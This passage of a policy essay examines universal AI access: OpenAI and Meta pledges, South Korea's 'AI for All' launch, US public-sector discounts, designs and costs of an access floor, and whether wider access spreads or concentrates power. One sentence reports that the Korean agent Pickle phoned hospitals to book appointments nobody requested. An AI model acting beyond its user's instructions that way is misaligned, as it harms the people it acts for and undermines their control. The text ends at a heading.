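Altman's statement about valuable tasks comes closest to effective access, because it concerns what users get done. But he didn't name any tasks or say how OpenAI would check whether people could do them. The June plan is more generous about quantity. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, think everyone should have AI "to use as much as they need", whereas today even the company's $500 plan has a usage limit. They gave no date for this. Their only date was March 2028, by which they think AI may be doing a significant share of OpenAI's own research.

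OpenAI set no deadline for its promise of personal AGI, so a farmer in Malawi who still has none in 2035 won't be able to show that the company broke it. OpenAI may also change its principles, though it promises to explain when and why. Altman can imagine periods when the company gives users less so that society can cope better with AI's risks. This reservation is reasonable because some models can find security holes in hospital software, but it makes the promise of access conditional.

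Altman also wrote that access isn't enough. He wants to ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and not just by AI companies. He didn't specify which decisions he meant or who would make them, so it is unclear whether the public would have any say in, for example, what the free plan includes. The next section discusses whether access spreads power without such a say.

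Zuckerberg would let an independent board approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He gave the board no similar role in ensuring the quality of the free version. People who want more computing power would buy it in a "dynamic auction". He expects the auction to give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people collectively value most.

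An auction measures value by what people will pay, and that depends on their income. Suppose the tailor on $200 a month and the architect on $5,000 both want the last free agent on a busy evening, and it would save each of them two hours. Those hours are worth $2.50 to the tailor and $62.50 to the architect, so the architect can easily outbid the tailor. If the tailor's work can wait, she might do better at three in the morning, when prices should be lower.

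### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea's programme had not launched as of 5 December 2026, but the government has scheduled it for 15 December. The companies involved were still carrying out final reviews on 2 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

South Korea's science ministry announced the programme on 13 July, promising a chatbot and an agent for public services, free and without usage limits (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). The offer covers all 52 million residents and runs through 2030, according to Stan (2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). About 23 million Koreans already used generative AI, but the ministry estimated that 21 million of them had only free versions of foreign services. The ministry wanted to spare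 them those versions' limits and to protect the country if a foreign company raised its prices or withdrew.

In August the ministry chose consortia led by the phone companies SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao from six applicants. Kim (2026), in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다*, reports that applicants could earn 50 points for accessibility and plans to win users, 30 for quality, reliability and security, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry. The scoring therefore gave more weight to reaching people than to the quality of the service, and so favoured companies with millions of customers.

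The consortia plan to fit their services to people's circumstances. SK Telecom will offer AI by phone call and text message for people who struggle with apps, and it wants its service to issue 83 kinds of official certificate. Kakao will put its chatbot inside KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, so users won't have to install anything. Its partner LG Uplus will add a version that works by phone. KT will build its service into a web portal and a television service as well as its own app.

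At least half of each service's model use must go to models developed in Korea. Operators must also give at least 30% to models from other Korean companies. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, describes this as another 30%, which would leave at most 20% for foreign models. If the 30% instead counts towards the half, foreign models could supply up to 50%. The rule gives Korean developers a market and makes the service harder for a foreign company to disrupt, but users may lose out when a foreign model would do the job better. Han quotes the policy expert Pranab Baruah, who calls the programme "essentially an industrial policy".

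### Will it be good enough?

Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that the Korean models weren't yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. On 1 December the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, claimed that the service had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI, as Song (2026) reported in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시*. The next day he said its quality matched that of global companies.

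Bae doesn't seem to have said which test or foreign models the 90% figure is based on. Most people would hardly notice the difference if the service completed nine benefit claims for every ten that a paid foreign model completes. But an average score on quiz questions would be a poor guide to whether people can use the service to claim a benefit.

No results from the beta test appear to be public. The ministry planned the test for September, then for October. At the start of December it was running the test for people involved in the service, who probably include few of the older people the phone line is meant for.

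Yoon (2026), in *챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데*, reports a 30 September survey of 1,000 Koreans. Only 10.4% knew what the programme involved, and 46.9% had never heard of it. About 37% expected it to be worse than foreign AI, while 15% expected it to be better. Nearly 88% had used generative AI in the past three months, so most already had something to compare it with. The survey left out everyone over 59, the group whose awareness matters most if phone and text services are to reach people who don't use AI yet.

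The programme has also lost a selling point. Unlimited free use was a clear advantage over ChatGPT in July, but OpenAI began to lift its own limits on free text chat in August. Bae emphasises paid-level quality and links to public services because he recognises that another ordinary free chatbot would have little appeal.

Those links will be limited at first. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps with taxes and official certificates. Lee's *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비* (2026) reports that agents to book train tickets or alert people to benefits should follow in 2027 if the government finds extra money. Bae expects the finished service at the end of that year.

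Companies' rules may limit what the agents can do. Lee reports that Korea's three mobile carriers don't let AI agents deal with their customer service lines on a user's behalf, partly because of identity checks. Two of those carriers, SK Telecom and KT, lead consortia in the programme, so unless they change their rules, their customers could get a free agent that can't call the carrier about a bill. The carriers have some reason for caution, since users of Pickle, a popular Korean agent, have reported that it phoned hospitals to make appointments nobody had asked for.

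### Can Korea afford unlimited use?

For the launch, the government is lending the consortia 512 Nvidia B200 chips. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) estimates that half of these chips could serve 18.4 million people a day, or about 72,000 per chip. One chip can generate about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. The estimate assumes that each user asks four questions a day, that answers average 500 tokens, and that peak demand is six times the average.

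Seo (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, reports that the government proposed a budget of 250 billion won for its 2027 plan, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve 10 million people a day. That is 5,000 users per chip, which gives each user 14 times as much computing power as in Nam's estimate. The extra capacity would allow for larger models, longer conversations and some work by agents.

At 5,000 users per chip, the 512 chips available this year would serve about 2.6 million people a day. Kakao alone hopes for 5 million monthly users by the end of December, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026). Many may not use the service every day, and the government expects operators to invest in their own capacity. But if too many people try the service in the first week, the operators will have to slow it down, switch to smaller models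 or break the promise of unlimited use.

The 2027 budget comes to 25,000 won a year for each daily user. Assuming 1,400 won to the dollar, that is about $18, less than one month of ChatGPT Plus. The ministry will let companies look for ways to earn money as agents use more tokens, provided basic functions stay free. Companies could therefore charge for the most useful agents.

Part of the money may also duplicate other spending. *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복* (Seo, 2026) reports that the National Assembly's budget office found similarities between AI for All and two other government AI services for the public.

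### American discounts for public employees

The main American government schemes of 2026 cover people who work for governments, not the public. Since 1 October, federal, state, local and tribal bodies have been able to get ChatGPT without the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, and they pay half price for usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) calls this "free access", but agencies still pay for what they use, according to the GSA, which negotiates purchases for the federal government.

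If each of an agency's 1,000 employees had an agent do one job the size of the baker's grant application every working day, 250 days of this would cost $775,000 at half the list price of $6.20 per job. The free licences would save the agency $180,000. An agency whose staff only chat would pay much less, but the licence price matters little to heavy users of agents.

OpenAI estimates that about 23 million public employees are eligible, and more than one million already had ChatGPT through earlier agreements. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* requires each agency to place and fund its own order, so eligible employees don't automatically get accounts. A clerk in a county that never orders, or that uses up its AI budget early in the year, has nominal access at best.

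The change in terms also shows how an introductory offer can create dependence. The previous federal deal cost $1 per agency for a year and included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, according to MeriTalk. It expired on 30 September, and agencies that had built ChatGPT into their work could then pay by usage, find another supplier or stop using it. The new terms last until the end of 2028 and require no minimum spending, so agencies can plan ahead and are free to leave. But staff who have spent two years building their routines around one company's tools may find it hard to switch.

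California's agencies can use OpenAI's offer, and the state has a separate agreement with Anthropic. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced in June that agencies could buy Claude at half price per seat, with free training for staff. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) presents the deal as a way to improve services for residents. Faster answers from a benefits office may well help residents, but the agreement doesn't give them their own AI to help contest the office's decisions.

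### Five designs for an access floor

A company can end a discount when the contract runs out and abandon a pledge at any time. An access floor is a minimum quantity and quality of AI service that a government guarantees to everyone. The proposal for universal basic agency gives a reason to have an access floor, but a government would still have to choose how to provide it.

| Design | Mechanism | Who pays | Gaming risk | Lock-in risk |
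|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly token allowance | People spend a fixed number of tokens with any approved provider | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a levy | Providers write longer answers to use up tokens, and people sell their allowances | Low if people can switch every month and take their files |
| Voucher | People get money they can spend only on AI | Taxpayers, or a levy | Providers raise prices because customers have vouchers | Low, unless providers insist on long contracts |
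| Public option | The government runs or commissions a free service that competes with private ones | Taxpayers | Operators chase user numbers instead of useful results | Fairly high, since users' records build up in one service and the state depends on its operators |
| Universal service duty | The law makes large providers offer everyone a basic plan of a set quality | Providers, and indirectly their paying customers | Providers make the basic plan slow or awkward so that people upgrade | High if the basic plan can't exchange files with rivals |
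| Public compute | The government buys or rents chips and shares them among universities, libraries and other bodies | Taxpayers | Applicants exaggerate their needs or resell their time | High for the state, which depends on a chip maker |

In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) proposes a token allowance for the United States. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified companies, and people could spend their monthly share on any certified model. He gives the hypothetical example of Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer has used it to reject a claim, but she has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier rejects Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share of OpenAI's computing power because it would give one company too much control.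 He also objects that Meta's auction does not guarantee anyone anything.

Letting people choose among providers strongly protects against lock-in, but tokens are an awkward unit for a guarantee. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much per token as output from GPT-6 Luna, so if the same allowance covered either model, almost everyone would choose Astra. The Treasury would have to set a different allowance for each model or give people a sum of money, which would turn the plan into a voucher. Equal token allowances would also provide less help in languages such as Odia.

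A voucher avoids these problems and buys more as prices fall. But it needs regular review, because the tasks people need done may grow faster than prices drop. Korea is also considering vouchers, partly to make its operators compete, according to Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격* (2026).

Frazier suggests paying for the floor with a levy on the largest AI companies' revenue, or with money from the Universal Service Fund, which already supports broadband. The levy seems better, because taking money away from broadband would leave some people with tokens but no internet connection to use them.

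Korea's programme comes close to a public option, although private companies run it. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested a "data dividend" that would give larger rewards to people who use the service more, because their use helps improve it. This would give people a reason to send pointless messages, and each message would cost the state money. It would also make usage figures a poor measure of whether people were benefiting.

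A universal service duty costs the government the least, but it would change little for ordinary text chat, which companies already offer for free. It could do more for reliability and for work done by AI agents. The regulator would have to define quality by the tasks a service must complete, such as preparing a tax appeal correctly, and update those tasks as models improve.

Public compute helps people who build AI services more than people who need to use them. Korea's 2027 proposal includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 advanced chips to develop frontier models. That is about fifteen times the budget of AI for All.

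A government could also combine designs. It might require companies to keep basic chat free, and it might give people vouchers for agents, which cost providers much more. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas for sharing AI's benefits but calls them "early and exploratory", so a government that wants to guarantee a minimum level of access will have to work out the details itself.

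### What a floor would cost

The basic calculation for a year is:

Cost = tokens per person × cost per token × population

Suppose a country of 52 million people, the size of South Korea, guarantees everyone the use of GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model. Each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens per answer, as in Nam's estimate. That comes to 730,000 tokens per person a year, at $10 per million. This leaves out the small cost of processing the questions.

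Each person also uses an agent for jobs the size of the baker's grant application, one a month in the low case and one a day in the high case. Each job uses 2 million tokens and costs $1.55 with caching, or about 78 cents per million tokens.

| | Low agent use | High agent use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens per person per year | 24 million | 730 million |
| Cost of agent work per person | $18.60 | $565.75 |
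| Cost of chat per person | $7.30 | $7.30 |
| Total per person | $25.90 | $573.05 |
| Total for 52 million people | $1.35 billion | $29.8 billion |

Chat accounts for more than a quarter of the cost in the low case and about 1% in the high case. A government can therefore promise unlimited chat with fairly little risk to its budget, but unlimited use of agents could cost over twenty times what it had planned.

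The choice of model matters as much as the amount of use. In the high case, the total cost would be about $1.7 billion with GPT-6 Luna and $119 billion with GPT-6.2 Astra. A generous guaranteed minimum would be affordable now if Luna could do most people's jobs properly.

For Korea's 10 million expected daily users, the low case would cost $259 million a year at these prices, compared with a budget of roughly $180 million. The budget would cover chat for all of them and about seven agent jobs per user per year. Korea may get more for its money because it rents chips directly instead of paying OpenAI's prices, though the budget must also cover other expenses.

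OpenAI's pledge covers a far larger population. In the high case, serving 8.3 billion people would cost about $4.8 trillion a year at today's prices, and even one job a day may be less than "as much as they need". Falling prices should reduce that cost, but growing use could offset the savings.

The calculation leaves out phones, mobile data and human help. Suppose the government also paid one adviser for every 10,000 residents to help people choose tasks and check results. At $40,000 each, 5,200 advisers would cost $208 million a year, or about 15% of the low case. For people like the second baker, that money might help more than spending it on tokens.

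## Whether wider access reduces the concentration of power

A government could guarantee every adult an AI agent and still leave a few companies to decide what those agents may do, what they cost and who gets stronger ones. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Access to AI helps people get many things that nobody opposes, such as a finished tax return. It is less clear whether access helps when a landlord, an employer or an AI company opposes them, because their opponent has AI too.

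### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often describe wider access as democratising AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people use the phrase to mean four things. Democratising use means making AI easier for more people to use, and democratising development means helping more people design and build it. Democratising profits means sharing out the money that companies make from building and controlling AI. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI's use, development and profits, including who may use a system and for what.

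Suppose one company gives a free agent to everyone in a country of 10 million people, where 2 million used AI before.

| | Before the giveaway | After the giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 2 million people | 10 million people |
| Ability to build | One company can train a model this good | One company can train a model this good |
| Income from AI | Profits go to the company's shareholders | Profits go to the company's shareholders |
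| Control over decisions | The company's board decides | The company's board decides |

The company would have kept a promise of universal use in full, and only the first row would have changed.

Spreading AI development, profits and governance takes different measures. For development, the AI company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers for a year, with money from the French government, to build BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. For profits, researchers have proposed a "windfall clause", in which a company binds itself to give away a meaningful share of its profits once they pass, for example, 1% of the world's economic output. For governance, a country could select a representative group of citizens by lottery, let them question experts and have them decide.

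Seger and colleagues put governance first because the public may not always want more access. An AI that discovers drugs can also discover poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research have much use for such an AI. Voters might prefer that a few licensed laboratories use it and that everyone can get the resulting medicines. Few people would then use the AI, but many more would share its benefits and the control over it. A restriction on access is therefore weak evidence that power is concentrated. It matters more who decided on the restriction and whether the public can reverse it.

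### How access can spread power

Wider access can reduce the concentration of power most directly by making expertise cheaper. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. They also expect agents to help people act together. Suppose a phone company overcharges 3,000 customers by $12 each. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon trying to recover $12, so the company keeps nearly all of the $36,000. If every customer had an agent that checked the bill, the agents could discover that thousands of people had the same complaint, then file it jointly or move everyone to a rival.

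Access can also create competitors. Sharp and colleagues point out that start-ups with good agents could run operations that used to require a large staff. A baker who can't afford a clerk might use an agent to take on wholesale orders and compete with a chain. And wider access lets more outsiders look for a model's faults, though serious testing usually requires more than a chat window.

These are mostly arguments about what agents could do, and nobody seems to have measured a shift in power. Larger organisations will use the same tools, and Sharp and colleagues warn that these organisations could overwhelm public consultations with swarms of agents. For example, if AI helps 500 residents write to the council to object to a new road, the road's builder might use agents to send 50,000 letters in favour.

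Companies can also shut people's agents out. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times have all added terms that restrict automated access. They see a legal standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Under it, an agent would need the platform's permission as well as the user's, so the phone company could ban the agents that check its bills.

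### How access can concentrate power

A company can make its AI available to everyone and still keep most of the gain. Stead and Hobbs list this as one way a developer might dominate the economy. Suppose an AI agent saves each of 10 million people $300 a year, and its provider charges each of them $250 a year. Each customer is $50 a year better off, and the company takes in $2.5 billion a year, which it can spend on chips, lobbying and buying rivals.

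Users also give the provider data, which can help it improve its models and attract more users. This effect may be weaker than people often assume. Korinek and Vipra (2024) say in *Concentrating Intelligence* that user data isn't the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging companies can benefit if extra data soon stops helping the leader.

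Dependence is probably a bigger problem. Suppose a city closes its benefits counters because everyone now claims through one company's agents. When the contract ends, the company doubles the price, and the city no longer has the staff to go back to the old system. The company could also change what the agents do, for example by having them recommend its business partners. A government with authority over a provider also has power over that provider's users. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for everyone.

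People have also had power because others needed them. Stead and Hobbs note that employers have needed workers, armies have needed soldiers, and governments have needed officials to carry out their orders. Daniel, who packs boxes in a warehouse, has little say over his rota, but he and his colleagues can strike. If robots packed the boxes, a strike would cost the company nothing, and a free AI agent on Daniel's phone would not restore that leverage.

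### A contest in which everyone gets more AI

The tailor from the section on cost wants to win a contract to make school uniforms, and a large clothing firm wants it too. Assume that the two bids differ only in how much AI effort went into them, and that each bidder's chance of winning equals their share of the total:

Tailor's chance = tailor's AI effort ÷ (tailor's AI effort + firm's AI effort)

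Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. Suppose the tailor starts with 1 unit of effort and the firm with 100. AI then gets cheaper and better, so the tailor can use 10 units and the firm 2,000.

| | Tailor's effort | Firm's effort | Tailor's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| After both get more AI | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
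| If the firm had also grown only tenfold | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| If the firm had not grown at all | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

The tailor has ten times as much AI as before, but her chance of winning has halved. Her chance would rise only if her AI effort grew by a larger factor than the firm's.

The formula makes the contest very lopsided because it assumes that each extra unit of effort adds as much to a bidder's strength as the last. If strength grew only with the square root of effort, the contest would be much less lopsided, but more AI for everyone would still lower the tailor's chance of winning, from 9.1% to 6.6%. A real school would also look at the stitching and the price, which could matter far more than the quality of the written bid.

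The tailor could greatly improve her chances by bidding jointly with others. If 300 tailors with 10 units each did so, they would have 3,000 units against the firm's 2,000, and a 60% chance of winning. They would have to share the work and agree on a price, which used to take so much time that few people tried. If agents make this coordination easier, they may help small businesses more than a bigger individual allowance would.

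*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that is consistent with this. AI agents traded in groups of three, in a market where the price was supposed to reveal whether a statement was true. More capable agents made more profit, but agents made less when their group was more capable on average. An agent's advantage therefore depended on how capable the others were, though the experiment didn't test the formula itself.

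For many tasks, more effort makes no difference beyond a certain point. Suppose a complete and correct benefits claim takes 5 units of AI effort. The tailor can't finish one with 1 unit but can with 10, and it doesn't matter to her that the clothing firm has 2,000. A guaranteed minimum of AI service is enough for tasks like this.

A task can change from one kind to the other. Claiming a benefit becomes a contest if the government has a fixed pot of money and pays the best-argued claims first. If the benefits office uses AI to search for reasons to refuse, a successful claim might soon take 20 units instead of 5. Rule-makers can also limit how far a contest escalates. The school could set a standard for uniforms, limit bids to two pages, and draw lots among the bids that meet the standard. With two adequate bids, the tailor would have a 50% chance of winning, but the school could no longer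 choose the bid it liked best.

### What happens when unequal agents negotiate

Researchers have started to measure how much money a person loses when a weaker agent bargains for them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale price and the buyer's agent a budget. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself.

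The researchers took 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of agents they compared. Their baseline was the price when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5.

A seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage than the price does. If a trader pays $80 for a bicycle and normally sells it for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts her profit from $20 to $10.50.

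Weaker agents also made mistakes that no sensible buyer would make. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a laptop, went over its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend, then paid more than the listed price.

All of those deals were simulated. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude sell their actual belongings to each other in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents did the rest themselves. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and carried out the deals from one. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time.

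For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one employee's broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

The employees didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 was the fairest, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The market was small and friendly, and the participants were volunteers, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will switch providers when their agents bargain badly.

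A stronger model isn't always a better negotiator. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment for a product, but only the buyer knew how much demand there was for it. When both models came from the same company, swapping which side had the stronger one moved the split of the gains by about 17 percentage points. When they came from different companies, general ability didn't predict results well. As a seller against the other two companies' best models, Google's best model kept 48% of the gains, while Alibaba's kept 27%.

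The least capable models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best. Guaranteeing people mid-range agents in place of the weakest ones could therefore prevent most of these deals, even if a company's better agent still gained more from the good ones. Capable models also left less value unclaimed, which can benefit both sides.

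The split of the gains depended most on how patient the two sides were. When the best models from different companies bargained with each other, buyers got 81% of the gains if they could wait longer than the seller, and 46% if the seller could wait longer. The researchers set patience as a number in the agents' instructions. Outside the experiment, a clothing firm can usually wait a month for a better offer, while a tailor may need the money by Friday to pay her rent, even if she has a better agent.

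### Market structure

A market can be good for users for a while even if most of the money goes to one or two companies. When Korinek and Vipra first described the AI market in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen AI developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. But at the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI had gone to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models.

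Korinek and Vipra doubt that such fierce competition will last. Training a leading model costs a great deal and each extra use costs little, so large companies have an advantage. If a model costs $1 billion to train and each customer brings in $10 more than they cost to serve, the company needs 100 million customers to break even. If the next model costs $10 billion, the company needs a billion customers, and fewer companies can find that many. The market may grow fast enough to support them all, but Korinek and Vipra don't think anyone can tell in advance.

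Some forces that protected earlier technology companies from competition are weaker in AI. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. Habit still keeps people with the service they know, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second one.

Even fewer companies supply AI developers. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. Users could choose among ten chatbots and still depend on the same few suppliers.

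Shares like these don't prove that a company can exploit its customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a company may have a large share because it is more efficient, and that each market needs separate analysis. A better test is whether the company could raise its price or lower its quality without losing many customers.

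### Telephones and rural electricity

The American telephone network shows that nearly everyone can get a service while one company controls it. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies started, and the number of telephones in the United States rose from under 300,000 to about six million by 1907, about half of which belonged to the independents. AT&T, which owned the Bell companies, then set out to connect the country in one network under its own management, and advertised this as "universal service". It bought many rivals and later operated as a regulated monopoly in most of the country. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 35% in 1920 to about 90% in 1970.

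Telephone subscribers could call almost anyone, but they had little say over the network. Most had to rent their telephones from AT&T. In the 1950s, the company even tried to stop customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. The federal regulator sided with AT&T until a court overruled it in 1956. Other companies' equipment got a real opening only in 1968, after another dispute, and a government antitrust suit led to AT&T's breakup in 1984. More than nine in ten households had a telephone by then, but it was courts and regulators, not the number of subscribers, that had loosened the company's control.

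In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had power from a utility. Private companies thought running lines to so few customers would cost too much. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest, mainly to customer-owned cooperatives. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity.

A member of a cooperative has one vote, however much electricity they use, and the members elect the board that sets the rates. Access, income and a good deal of control therefore spread together. But many cooperatives owned only the lines and bought their electricity from private companies or federal dams, and few members vote in some board elections today.

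An AI cooperative would face the same limits more severely. A group of libraries could buy the machine described in the section on compute, run an open-weight model on it and let users elect the cooperative's board. Nobody could then raise their price or switch the model off. But AI models, unlike kilowatt-hours, can differ greatly in quality, and the libraries would still have to wait for some company to release a better one. Electricity also mostly helps people do things for themselves, so a farmer with an electric milking machine doesn't lose much if a neighbour has two.

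### Why unreleased models matter most

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Gaining that much power would be hard with a model that everyone can use, because rivals, journalists and other governments would have it too. It would be easier with a much stronger model that nobody else has.

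Such a lead could also grow by itself, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. The company with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster than its competitors can, and its lead keeps growing if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. OpenAI's researchers already use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day to develop AI.

A promise to release every model eventually doesn't solve the problem of concentrated power, because the same delay matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the public always gets a model six months after the company does. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the company's own model is 1.4 times as capable as the public's. If it doubles every month, the company's model is 64 times as capable. The public's models improve faster in the second case, but they are much further behind the company's.

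So far the gap has been fairly short. A company can also have good reasons to hold a model back, such as giving hospitals time to fix their software. But the people who hold it back benefit from the lead in the same way whatever their reasons.

A private lead in AI could also remove a check on leaders. Presidents have needed generals and officials who might refuse an order, and chief executives have needed boards and senior staff. Stead and Hobbs worry that a leader with loyal AI systems could do without them. If an AI will carry out an order that a colonel would have refused, giving the colonel access to a chatbot does little to restore that check.

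It therefore matters a great deal who controls the companies that build these models. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than investors, elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

There is a case for giving trustees some control of Anthropic. Shareholders who want quick profits will find it harder to make the company release a dangerous model, and the trustees have less to gain from a rising share price than investors do. But Claude's users have no vote in how the company is governed, however many of them there are. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would spread some of the income from AI but not control over it.

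### What would shift power

Portability means that people can take their data when they leave. If an agent has kept the baker's accounts and supplier emails for two years, he can leave much more easily if he can download them in a form that another company's agent can read. The files would need to include what the agent has learned about his business, such as which customers pay late. The right to take his data helps him little unless he has a decent alternative to switch to.

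Interoperability lets different companies' systems work together. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for APIs, so that a business can change its AI model without rewriting its software. Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may send an agent to use any website they are entitled to use themselves. A site could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, would have to use the least restrictive means available, and would have to disclose how it treats agents. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for. Some of the burden would fall on websites, which would have to tell honest agents from fraudulent ones instead of blocking them all.

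Competition rules can stop companies from closing off the alternatives. In October 2024, OpenAI required investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, to agree not to invest in its rivals. Regulators could forbid such terms, and they could review mergers and exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies. They could also require companies to offer similar customers the same service at the same price, as rules for public utilities do. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. But strict rules could make services worse or more expensive, since a company that owns its chips and data centres can sometimes offer a better service for less.

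Public or cooperative ownership can spread income and control as well as use, but it can also replace one concentration of power with another. A government that ran the only AI people could use could see what its critics were asking and cut them off. Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing universal access through a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard for people to switch. A public service is safer if its officials can't read citizens' conversations and people can use a private service instead.

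These measures help people deal with a service they already use, but they do much less about unreleased models, since people can't switch away from a system they have never had. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools, which would weaken the feedback loop but could also give more people access to dangerous tools.

The alternative is oversight that a company has to obey. Seger and colleagues favour assemblies of ordinary people that represent the affected population, because volunteers tend to already have a stake or a strong opinion. Meta has run a near-global process of this kind, but a company that only consults an assembly can ignore its answer. To shift power, an oversight body would need to know which models exist inside the company and who is using them. It would also need legal authority to stop a release or order a wider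 one, and members whom the company can't dismiss. Such a body would itself be powerful, so a court or legislature would need to be able to overrule it.

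## Measuring effective access and detecting nominal access

Measuring effective access means starting with people who need a task done and checking how many of them can do it with the service. Health researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, and most of their methods would work for AI if companies and governments collected the data.

### Tanahashi's stages of coverage

In 1978, T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization objected to judging health services only by whether people were within reach of them. He proposed counting people at five stages between the offer of a service and its benefit. According to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* (Karim and de Savigny, 2023), few researchers took notice of the idea for about thirty years, partly because it came without a method of measurement.

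*Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* defines the stages of coverage. Availability coverage is the people for whom a service is available, and accessibility coverage is those who can use it. Acceptability coverage is those who are willing to use it, contact coverage is those who do use it, and effectiveness coverage is those who receive effective care.

*Towards leaving no one behind in North Macedonia* (Koller, Janeva and colleagues, 2024) uses a broad meaning of accessibility that includes price, opening times and whether people can get information in their own language. Most obstacles of cost and accommodation therefore arise at this stage. A user's skill matters mostly at the last stage.

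Effective coverage puts the result into a single number. *Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment* gives this formula:

Effective coverage = (U ÷ N) × Q

N is the number of people who need the service, U is the number of them who use it, and Q is the quality of what they get. In medicine, Q is the health gain people receive divided by the most they could gain from an ideal service. For AI, Q can be the share of users who complete a set task to an agreed standard. U ÷ N alone is called crude coverage, and it can be as high for a useless service as for an excellent one.

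### A worked example

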